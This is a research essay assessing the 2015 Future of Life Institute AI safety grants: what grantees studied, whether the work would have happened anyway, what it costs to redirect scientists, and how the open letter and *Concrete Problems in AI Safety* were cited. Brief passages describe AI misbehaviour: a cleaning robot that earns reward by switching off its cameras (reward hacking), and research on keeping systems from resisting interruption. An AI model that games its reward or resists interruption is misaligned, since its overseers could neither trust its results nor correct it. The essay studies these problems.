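Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received his grant for work on what he called unknown unknowns. A classifier that has learned a thousand kinds of object will assign every object to one of those thousand, even if it belongs to none of them. The project partly continued earlier work, as his group had published a benchmark for anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual data, in 2013. According to the progress report in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, the team spent part of the first year rebuilding its benchmarks, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. The project's one paper on the institute's list, which explains why some anomaly detectors need so few examples (typically between 500 and 2,000), would have fitted easily into his earlier programme.

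Other first-year work was closer to the proposal. The team tested conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the right one is usually among them. It worked well on familiar kinds of objects. But when the team added new kinds, random forests, a common type of classifier, became more confident in their wrong answers as their training data grew. A deep network trained on small photographs made a similar mistake with images from a video game.

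The main result came in 2018, two years after the institute compiled its list. Dietterich's team gave each object an anomaly score and worked out how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Because nobody has labelled examples of every unknown kind of object, the team used a large unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how many unknown objects it contains.

A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled objects are of unknown kinds. In the labelled data, 95% of familiar objects score below a certain threshold, so we'd expect 855 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample to do the same. If 856 of all 1,000 objects score below it, only about one of them is of an unknown kind, and the system flags the other 99. It also wrongly flags about 45 familiar objects. A real sample would have to be much larger, because chance alone could easily change the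 855 by six or seven. With enough data, and as long as the estimate of the number of unknown objects isn't too low, the team could guarantee with high probability that the system flags, say, 99% of them.

The grant therefore seems to have shifted Dietterich's research somewhat, from detecting unusual data in general to guaranteeing that a system will detect inputs unfamiliar to it. The early list doesn't show most of this change, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the 29 continuing papers. But Dietterich signed the letter, attended the Puerto Rico conference and was president of AAAI at the time, so he may already have been moving in this direction.

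He also kept working on the subject. In 2019 he and Dan Hendrycks published a widely used test of how well image classifiers cope with noise, blur, snow and fog. In 2022, well after the longest grants had ended, he was still writing about how deep networks handle unfamiliar objects.

### Liang, Steinhardt and failure detection

Percy Liang of Stanford won $255,160 for a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). One aim was to detect, while a system is running, that the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Liang and his doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt soon made progress on a closely related problem. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), they showed how to estimate a model's error rate in new conditions without any labelled data from those conditions.

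That sounds impossible, but it can work if the data come in three parts that give independent evidence about the right answer. A simplified version has three predictors, each of which looks at one part and chooses between two labels. Their accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and they make their errors independently. Predictors 1 and 2 agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

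p₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which can be rearranged as

2p₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. With three equations and three unknowns, we can solve for each accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2p₁₂ − 1)(2p₁₃ − 1) / (2p₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 90%. We can measure the agreement rates without knowing any correct labels. An accuracy of 10% would also solve the equation, so we have to assume that the predictors are right more than half the time. Steinhardt and Liang make a similar assumption, because no one could tell from unlabelled data that two labels had swapped meanings.

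Their full method is more general: it handles many labels and can estimate how confident a model is in its mistakes as well as how many it makes. In their experiment, its estimates closely tracked a digit classifier's error as they progressively dimmed the test images. But they had built each image from three different images of the same digit so that the parts would be independent. The parts of a real photograph rarely are, and they acknowledge that the independence assumption is the most restrictive part of the method.

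The mathematics comes from the method of moments, which Liang had been using with other students since at least 2013. The question of how a system can detect its own failures looks newer for him. Steinhardt and Liang say a 2015 talk by Léon Bottou, who wanted machine learning systems to come with contracts as ordinary software does, partly motivated their work. They cite neither the letter nor the priorities paper. The grant may have encouraged Liang to apply familiar tools to a safety problem, but it was not the only influence in that direction.

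Liang's later work is fairly good evidence that his interest was real. In 2018 he, Steinhardt and Aditi Raghunathan published one of the first defences against adversarial examples to come with a mathematical guarantee. By then Open Philanthropy was funding his research with a grant to Stanford of $1,337,600 for July 2017 to July 2021, more than five times the 2015 grant. His plans included robustness to attack, verification and models that can indicate when they are uncertain. He expected to spend about 20% of his research time on this work, with three graduate students.

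Liang kept working on the topic after the first grant, but another funder was paying for it, so his case doesn't show whether he would have continued without funding. It does suggest that the 2015 grant helped a funder with much more to spend find someone worth supporting.

Steinhardt became more involved in AI safety than Liang did. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and Open Philanthropy later named his Berkeley lab among the groups working on alignment. But he also led a separate 2015 award for a summer school that covered AI safety, so he evidently cared about the subject before Liang's project began.

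### Workshops, courses and later careers

In its annual report for 2016, the institute credits the grants with 15 workshops and five academic courses. It also counts more than 60 other events that grantees attended, but these are weak evidence of the grants' effect because well-known researchers receive many invitations anyway. Russell alone listed 19 talks and panels.

Some of the funded events brought new people together. In June 2016, Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and others ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at ICML. Speakers discussed adversarial attacks, learning that accounts for risk, and proofs that a learned policy obeys a formal rule. Dietterich thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions, though he was one of the organisers. Open Philanthropy also judged the workshop useful for building the field.

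MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops the same summer, with over 50 people from 25 institutions. Many were already involved in safety, but some were students or junior researchers who later became prominent in the field, including Jan Leike, who went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

The courses included both new and existing ones. Russell, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" at Berkeley in spring 2016. At Harvard, Joshua Greene, who worked on Rossi's project, taught a seminar that ran from the evolution of morality to superintelligent machines. André Platzer's Carnegie Mellon course on the foundations of cyber-physical systems is also listed, but he had taught it before the grant. Evans wrote an online textbook on inferring people's preferences, which could reach many more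 people than a seminar.

The largest award, for Bostrom's joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, had the least visible result. The centre was meant to develop and test policies for advanced AI before such AI existed. It held two workshops in its first year, one on controlling AI systems and one on policy. It also supported a paper by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to train a system so that it doesn't learn to resist interruptions. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions another workshop, on bad actors and AI, that the Oxford and Cambridge institutes ran together.

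After that, there is little record of work under the centre's own name. The Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted it, later ran a larger programme on AI governance, which became an independent organisation in 2021. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Nobody seems to have published an account of how much the 2015 award contributed to the governance programme.

Some of the smallest awards went to people who later became influential. Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that act as a human overseer would want, without consulting the overseer each time. Long Ouyang received $99,750 to improve software that writes programs from a few examples. He complained that existing tools were truthful but not helpful, since a tool asked for a word beginning with "a" might return just "a". Christiano later led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Ouyang led the 2022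 paper that applied the method to GPT-3.

Both lead authors held 2015 grants, but Christiano was already committed to alignment, and Ouyang's project grew out of his research on how people interpret language. Both did their later work at OpenAI, which had far more money. The reviewers may have been good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

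The institute wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed", but parts of its application process favoured projects that continued applicants' existing work. Full proposals had to explain how the project fitted the applicant's present research programme. Reviewers also had to consider the team's qualifications and the chance of success, which are easier to judge for someone who has already done similar work. These rules are a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but they make it harder to fund research that would not have been done anyway.

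In August 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it was far from clear that most would have. About a year and a half into the projects, it gave a more detailed view:

| Open Philanthropy's description | Projects | Would similar work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No view given |
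| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely |
| Rationality training and a summer school | 2 | No view given |

These descriptions cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, and some may overlap. If only the nine "unlikely" projects would not have been done without the grants, they make up about a quarter of the total. If the same is true of every project except the 14 in the policy and effective altruism rows, the figure is 62%. The share of the money that went to such projects was probably lower than their share of the total number, because Bostrom's award, by far the largest, almost certainly belongs in one of those two rows.

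Even this wide range depends on the impressions of one funder, Open Philanthropy, which said it had low confidence in them because it hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. The judgements came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and had co-written the priorities paper. He knew the projects well, but he was not an independent judge. Six of the roughly eight projects that owed their funding to Open Philanthropy's contribution appeared to have gone fairly well after a year, and two had made less progress than expected. These results don't show whether somebody else would have funded the projects.

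Whether work depended on a grant is also a separate question from whether it was new. AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, had chosen its subject before the competition, so its work counts as continuing. But Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that the $49,310 grant from the competition and another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, and that the group no longer urgently needed support. About 85% of that money came from the 2015 grant, so without it the group would probably have done much less. Russell's paper, by contrast, was highly original, but he would probably have written it anyway.

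Open Philanthropy's main reply was that the grants were meant to do more than produce research. This was the field's first formal call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy wanted it to go well enough that mainstream academics would take the subject seriously. Turning away talented applicants might have discouraged them from ever working on safety. On this view, a grant for work that somebody else would have funded can still be worthwhile if it brings the researcher into contact with others who care about safety.

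This argument is reasonable, and the careers of Hadfield-Menell and Liang fit it quite well. But it's hard to test, because almost any grant programme could claim to be building a field. Open Philanthropy picked out only four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. The three histories above are of unusually successful researchers, so they probably make the programme look better than a random sample would.

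The programme was weakest in deep learning, the area that mattered most afterwards. Open Philanthropy noticed in 2015 that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and none of the 43 titles on the list mentions deep learning or neural networks. There were exceptions. Fuxin Li, then at Georgia Tech, received $121,642 to predict when a deep network will be wrong, and his proposal described the tiny changes to images that fool such networks. Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne received $98,532 to build tools for testing how easily an attacker could mislead a learning system. The two projects received about 3% of the money, and both were close to the problem that soon became one of the largest topics in safety.

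## How much money does it take to change what a scientist studies?

Most winners of the 2015 grants continued research they had already begun. Studies of other funders suggest that this is normal. Scientists rarely move far from their existing work for money, and many of those who do drift back when the funding ends. The best-known estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's direction comes from biomedicine, and by that estimate the 2015 grants were far too small to redirect many scientists.

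### The price of a small move

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends most of its money on projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets money aside for one-off competitions on topics it chooses, such as new technology for studying the microbes in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) studied how much money these competitions must offer before a scientist will work on something different.

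NIH staff told Myers that they issue these calls partly because Congress asks for research on a subject and partly to fill gaps in what the agency funds. The director of one NIH institute said the calls could "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". The Future of Life Institute hoped for much the same in 2015.

To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, Myers compared its text with the scientist's earlier papers, using the formula that the PubMed database uses to suggest related articles:

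Sim(a, b) = w₁ₐ × w₁ᵦ + w₂ₐ × w₂ᵦ + …

Here a and b are the two documents, and each w is the weight of one topic in one of them. A topic weighs more if it appears often in the document and in few other documents. Other things equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. The score therefore rises a lot if both documents discuss the Zika virus, but barely changes if they share a common topic such as cells.

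These distances are small, and most outsiders would call all three projects in Myers's example the same kind of work. In the example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be about as close to that trial as work on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer would be something like a dengue vaccine trial, again in rhesus monkeys.

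Myers then treated the decision to apply as a trade-off. In simplified form,

chance of applying = β₁ × similarity + β₂ × money + β₃ × expected rivals + other factors

The ratio β₁/β₂ gives the price of changing direction, which is the extra money that makes up for one unit less of similarity. The difficulty is the rivals. A large pot of money attracts more of them, which makes it less appealing to each applicant, and no record shows how many rivals a scientist expected. Myers estimated that number in three steps:

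1. Predict each scientist's chance of applying from the similarity, the money and the call's other features.
2. For each scientist, add up everyone else's chances to get the expected number of rivals.
3. Estimate the equation again with that number included.

The data contain about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the estimate, one standard deviation more similarity between scientist and call raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, and one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. It therefore takes about 4.3 standard deviations more money (17.5 / 4.1) to offset one standard deviation less similarity. Three versions that measure similarity in other ways give figures from 3.2 to 5.6. Without the correction for rivals, the 4.3 would have been 6.8, because competition reduces the appeal of a well-funded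 call.

Most of the response comes from scientists whose work already closely matches the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top percentile of similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimates that a move of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a $400,000 grant with a one-in-four chance counts as $100,000. In the abstract of the 2018 working version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers equates this increase to an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year. In the abstract of the published article, Myers gives no dollar figure and says only that even a small change takes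 a substantial amount of funding.

The true cost of getting a scientist to change subjects may be somewhat lower than estimated. If NIH uses targeted calls for subjects that scientists dislike, and offers more money to compensate, the estimate will understate how much money affects what they study.

In practice, NIH's first-year awards under targeted calls were about 9% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Neither increase is close to fourfold, which would make sense if the calls mainly attract people who are already close to the topic.

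### How long the winners stayed

Myers also tracked what applicants published afterwards, in a sample of 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 ordinary ones. He used the way NIH divides its money to compare winners with losers of similar quality. Specialists in a branch of science score an application, but it then competes for the budget of one institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. One application can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected, depending on which others compete for the same money.

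Myers used each application's distance from the funding line to predict whether it would win, then compared applicants whose chances differed because of that distance. An application one standard deviation farther from the line was about 25 percentage points less likely to win in ordinary competitions and 17 points less likely in targeted ones.

Winners of targeted grants published work closer to the topic of the grant call than comparable applicants who lost, but according to Myers's summary this effect faded after four to five years. The average award was $1.91 million, nearly five times its first-year amount of $399,000, which suggests about five years of funding. The winners therefore seem to have stayed closer to the topic for about as long as the funding lasted.

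British grants show a similar pattern. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched researchers funded to work on topics the funder had chosen with researchers funded to work on their own topics. The study covered 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those working on the funder's topics changed their research more, but when the grants ended, both groups tended to move back towards what they had studied before.

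### Does it matter who wins?

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared researchers who won grants from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with those who applied and lost and those who could have applied but didn't. Rejected applicants moved towards the topic of a call about as much as winners did.

The working version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covers 21 grant calls between 2011 and 2018, with 152 winning applications and 1,074 losing ones. Mancuso and Broström scored how similar each scientist's papers were to each call, from five years before it to five years after. They matched winning and losing applicants on seniority, publications and similarity to the call in each of the five years before it, then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

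| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Winners also didn't publish significantly more papers than losers, so many extra unrelated papers can't be hiding a shift among the winners. The applicants' movement levelled off from about the third year, so a larger shift among the winners was unlikely to follow.

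Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people new ideas and collaborators, and that many unsuccessful applicants then find money elsewhere. Applicants may also have been heading towards the topic already, for reasons that can't be seen in five years of earlier papers. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge in the published version that they can't fully separate these explanations. The movement was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

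In Norway and Switzerland, the Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than ordinary grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' work as a whole changed much less. A list of papers from a grant programme, like the Future of Life Institute's list of 43, can therefore make it look as if grantees' research changed more than it did.

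Energy research is the main exception. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won US government grants with similar scientists without them. The winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to bring new people into clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation. Some of this shift may have happened even if the applications had failed, as in Sweden. Still, the difference between agencies suggests that programme design matters. Like ARPA-E, the Future of Life Institute looked for newcomers, but ARPA-E awards commonly run to millions of dollars.

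### The arithmetic for 2015

The 2015 grants totaled about $7 million and could last up to three years. Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million award was much larger than the others, so it makes sense to show the average without it as well.

| | All awards | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $7.0 million | $5.5 million |
| Number of awards | 37 | 36 |
| Average award | about $190,000 | about $150,000 |
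| Average per year, over three years | about $63,000 | about $51,000 |
| As a share of $1 million a year | 6% | 5% |

At $1 million a year each, shifting the research of all 37 grant leaders by one standard deviation for three years would have cost $111 million. The actual budget of $7 million would have paid for two of them. There were about 300 applications, so the average applicant could expect about $23,000, or less than $8,000 a year.

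This calculation is too pessimistic if we take it literally. Myers's price is for a typical scientist, but a call for proposals attracts those who find it easiest to change topics. Some AI researchers in 2015 were probably already curious about safety, and a small grant may have been enough to get them to study it. A grant can also change only part of a person's research.

Even so, studies of other funders suggest that most applicants to a programme of this size would already be close to the topic, and that the few who changed topic would mostly go back when the money ended.

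The early publications mostly continued the grantees' previous work, which fits the first prediction, though the application rules also favoured such work. The second prediction is harder to check, because the few grantees whose later careers are well documented were unusually successful.

Funding people who already work in a field can still be a good way to get more research done. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites evidence that targeted money causes temporary shifts, warns that research outside a team's usual area may have less impact, and favours funding researchers who already work on the subject. A programme that followed this advice could increase the amount of safety research while changing very few people's interests.

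### Is biomedicine a fair comparison?

Computer scientists can probably change topic for less money than biomedical researchers can. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, as Myers notes, while many AI researchers in 2015 could test a new idea on computers they already had. But a researcher who changes topic also has to learn a new literature and gives up some of the advantage of years of specialised knowledge. If computer scientists needed a tenth as much money as biomedical researchers to change topic, they would need $100,000 a year, still about twice the average 2015 grant excluding Bostrom's. The typical grant would be enough only if they needed about a twentieth as much.

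The Swedish calls included software, cybersecurity and big data, but they are of limited use here because Mancuso and Broström report one average across all fields.

Students and postdocs are another reason for caution, because they give up less specialised knowledge when they change topics. A professor who barely changes direction can use a grant to hire a student who then spends a whole career on the new topic. Tracking only the grant leader's research would miss this effect.

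However, training new people isn't necessarily cheap. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) estimated how US Department of Energy funding affects the number of doctoral dissertations on each energy technology. Funding and student interest can both rise because a technology looks promising, so the researchers looked at the difference between what the department requested and what Congress gave it, and used only the part they couldn't predict from politics and past patterns.

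In these preliminary results, 10% more funding led to about 2% to 4% more dissertations, and each extra dissertation cost $3 million to $6 million. At that rate, $7 million would produce one or two. The figure is a poor guide to costs in AI, because energy research needs expensive facilities and much of the department's money goes to organisations other than universities. Dugoua and colleagues also cite earlier work in which new inventors responded less than inventors already working on clean energy, so newcomers aren't always the easiest to attract.

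The comparison also leaves out a call's effect on a topic's reputation, because Myers's price covers only the effect of money. If a researcher avoids safety because colleagues might think it foolish, a public call with respected reviewers could remove that obstacle for little money.

Signals can affect what scientists write. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined economics papers after the US government began flagging words related to gender, race and the environment in grant documents. Economists used the words less even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. But the study measured vocabulary, so some economists may have continued the same research in different words. Frightening people away from a topic is also probably easier than attracting them to one.

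The Swedish results suggest that the 2015 call could have influenced people who received no money. About 260 applicants lost, seven times as many as won. If they shifted their research as much as rejected applicants did in Sweden, most of the programme's effect on research topics would have been outside the 37 funded projects. The effect would probably have been weaker for most of them, because they submitted only a short summary. In Sweden, the shift was somewhat stronger among applicants whose proposals reached external review. The losing finalists are therefore the most useful people to follow, but their names are confidential.

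## Who cited the letter, and what did they use it for?

People seem to have cited the letter and the priorities paper mostly to show that safe AI matters, and only rarely as a source of research problems. They more often took problems from the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published 17 months after the letter. This judgement is based on a few prominent documents, because no published study seems to break the citations down by year or field.

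### Counting citations

A count from a citation database would be hard to interpret, because there are at least five texts to cite. The letter is on the Future of Life Institute's website, and Russell and colleagues also published it in *AI Magazine*, under ten names, as a letter to the editor. The priorities paper has three versions, one of them in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. The letter and the paper have almost the same title. A database may split one work's citations between several records, or count citations of the letter as citations of the paper.

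Signatures are easier to date. The letter had nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed it, according to the editor's note beside the text by Russell and colleagues, and 8,600 in June 2016, according to Amodei and colleagues. More than a third of all signatories signed in the first week, so interest in the letter as news faded quickly, though researchers may have kept using the text.

How papers used the letter matters more for judging its influence than how many cited it. A citation that supplies a paper's problem or method is better evidence of influence than one that only motivates the paper. If a paper on drone navigation cites the letter to show that many people care about safe AI, removing the citation would change only one sentence of the introduction. But a paper that tests a method on a problem defined in earlier work depends on that work for the question its experiment was meant to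 answer.

Anyone could estimate the share of motivating citations to within about 10 percentage points by applying this test to 100 citing papers drawn at random from all five records.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it causes unexpected harm. Amodei was then at Google Brain, and his five co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrate their five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

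- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask someone about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
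- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Much of this was familiar. The reward hacker closely resembles the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner in the priorities paper. Russell and colleagues also covered wages, liability, weapons and self-modifying machines, whereas Amodei and colleagues chose only problems "ready for experimentation today". They described these problems in terms of reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which machine learning researchers already used every day, and proposed experiments for each one.

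Their treatment of side effects shows how this works. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box is indifferent to everything else in the room, and nobody can list every object it shouldn't break. One could instead penalise any change to the surroundings. In simplified form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is its state now, d is the distance between the two, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty would also make the robot resist changes made by other people, such as a colleague moving a chair. A better version replaces s₀ with the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing, so the robot isn't penalized when the colleague moves the chair.

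This version has problems too. Doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures distance, because a spinning fan could count as unchanging or as constantly changing. Each flaw suggests a small simulation for testing the next idea.

Researchers did build such simulations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments. In one, a program has to reach its destination without making a change it can't undo. The guide also calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and uses its five problems as headings.

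For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues proposed building a speech recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. One existing technique for estimating errors in new conditions gives each recording x a weight:

weight = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

The fraction divides how common such recordings are in use by how common they were in training. Suppose 90% of the training recordings were clean and 10% noisy, but users' recordings are half and half. The system gets 5% of clean recordings and 30% of noisy ones wrong, so its error rate on the training mix is 7.5%. Weighting clean recordings by 0.5/0.9 and noisy ones by 0.5/0.1 raises the estimate to 17.5%, which is the error rate users would experience.

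If noisy recordings were very rare in training, a few of them would get very large weights and the estimate would be unreliable. The technique also assumes that a given sound has the same correct transcription in both settings, which nobody can check without labelled data from users. A student with a speech dataset could start working on these problems within days. It is much less obvious what experiment to run on the priorities paper's question of how a self-modifying system could prove its successor safe.

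*Concrete Problems* mentions the letter and the priorities paper in one sentence each, in a section near the end on related efforts. Amodei and colleagues note that the priorities paper discusses accidents more briefly, among other topics. They credit informal posts by two of their co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, as inspiration. The letter might have encouraged those posts, since Christiano's date from 2015, but it was background to the paper rather than the source of its list of problems.

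"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used research funded by the 2015 grants more directly, as possible approaches to two of its five problems. It discusses Russell's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a possible way to avoid side effects, and the method of estimating errors without labels that Steinhardt had worked on with Percy Liang as a possible way to handle distributional shift.

### The White House documents of 2016

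In October 2016 the US government published a plan for federal AI research and a policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report reproduces the descriptions of all five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Several speakers at a government workshop on safety had mentioned that paper, and Amodei also spoke there.

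The chapter on ethics, law and society in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) quotes the priorities paper's argument that deciding what counts as good behaviour requires technical knowledge as well as ethics. The rest of the chapter makes much the same case for bringing disciplines together, so this is a motivating citation. The footnote gives the letter's title and web address instead of the paper's, so a search for citations of the paper could easily miss it.

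Hector Munoz-Avila, the National Science Foundation official who had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, is among those thanked for helping to write, edit and review the plan. He may have suggested the quotation, though there is no record that he did. But at least one senior official was interested in such risks before the letter. Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the plan, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

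The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 150 times the total of the 2015 grants. Even a slight influence on that spending could have mattered more than the grants did, but a quotation in a planning document is weak evidence that the letter influenced it.

The government had also asked the public for advice and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts some of them. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four research topics as "shovel ready": scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning, and making sure that people can interrupt a system. For all of these except reward hacking, it cited recent work by winners of the 2015 grants or their teams. Bostrom held the largest grant, so this was not an independent endorsement. X, Google's sister company, called the five concrete problems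 "the right technical challenges" for safer products, but Google researchers had helped to write the list, so this endorsement was not independent either.

### Later research agendas

Critch and Krueger set out 29 research directions for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, and compared them with five earlier agendas, including the priorities paper and *Concrete Problems*. They matched their direction on formal verification to the priorities paper's heading of the same name, and their direction on learning preferences to its heading on validity. They also saw their work on systems that serve several people at once as addressing the priorities paper's questions about law and ethics.

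They say only that their directions "may be viewed as" approaches to the older priorities, which suggests that they noticed the match afterwards. They take alignment, one of their key concepts, from a 2014 MIRI agenda, which predates the letter. The 2015 grants more plausibly influenced their last direction, which asks what roles people could keep in an economy full of AI systems. That direction builds on Critch's research into when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and the Future of Life Institute lists Critch's 2016 paper on that question among the results of Benja Fallenstein's grant.

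Researchers were still using *Concrete Problems* eight years after it appeared. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses that paper's categories to explain safety risks, though it also describes a later survey with a broader scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list of problems "commonly cited" and compares three of them with real cases to find what the definitions leave out.

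| Citing document | Cited work | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Letter and priorities paper | Background |
| National Science and Technology Council, research plan | Priorities paper, with a footnote to the letter | Motivation |
| Critch and Krueger | Priorities paper | Comparison |
| Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on human preferences | *Concrete Problems* | Motivation |
| National Science and Technology Council, policy report | *Concrete Problems* | Examples of safety problems |
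| *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* | *Concrete Problems* | Problems and headings |
| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | *Concrete Problems* | Categories of risk |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* | *Concrete Problems* | Definitions to test |

None of the three documents that cite the letter or the priorities paper takes a research problem from either one. Three documents are too few to estimate a proportion, and these are prominent ones that may not be typical. Some researcher may have read the priorities paper's paragraph on verification and then worked on that problem for years.

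### Links between people

Amodei is the clearest personal link between the grants and *Concrete Problems*. In 2015 he helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications, so he probably read many of the roughly 300 proposals a year before he published *Concrete Problems*. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy named four research directions it found particularly promising. *Concrete Problems* covers two of them, robustness to changes of context and calibrated uncertainty, under distributional shift.

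Amodei could have got these ideas from the applications. But he had also worked on speech recognition, and some of the paper's authors had seen such systems make confident errors on noisy recordings. He was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so he could equally well have given the ideas to the funder.

Two of his co-authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had closer ties to the grants because each had held one. The paper acknowledges Christiano's by number. Amodei and colleagues also thank Shane Legg, Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, who had all signed the letter, for detailed feedback. They thank Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the priorities paper, for helpful discussions.

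These links show that the people behind the letter and the grants had opportunities to influence *Concrete Problems*, and that a grant paid for some of Christiano's time. They can't show that the paper wouldn't exist without the letter or the grants. The field was so small that almost any two people in it had some connection. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dewey, who helped run the grants competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of its decision-makers, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's partner organisation. Better evidence would be a dated record of someone changing their plans, such as an email in which Amodei said that an application had given him the idea for the paper.

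### Did the letter make safety respectable?

The Future of Life Institute claims to have helped AI safety "go mainstream". In its 2016 annual report, it argues that the media often referred to its 2015 open letters and that citations in the White House reports helped establish safety as a research topic. The research plan does cite the letter, so the claim about citations has some support. The institute also points to its January 2017 conference, which about 160 people attended, twice as many as its previous one in Puerto Rico.

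Some of the annual report's other figures are less convincing. It counts 36 AI safety events that the institute's members attended, spoke at or helped to organise in 2016, and describes this as an increase of 36 on the year before. That would mean there were none in 2015, even though the Puerto Rico conference took place that year.

Participants' accounts broadly support the institute. Open Philanthropy praised the conference for bringing together an impressive group and leading to a "decisive result". Thomas Dietterich thought a research community was forming by 2016. But Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the grants and Dietterich had won one, so both had reason to see progress.

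The 2016 responses to the White House are more useful, because several came from people with no stake in the programme. In the excerpts that MIRI chose, Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, a leading society in the field, calls research on safer and more robust AI urgent and asks the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The letter may have helped prompt this request, but AAAI had already run its panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09.

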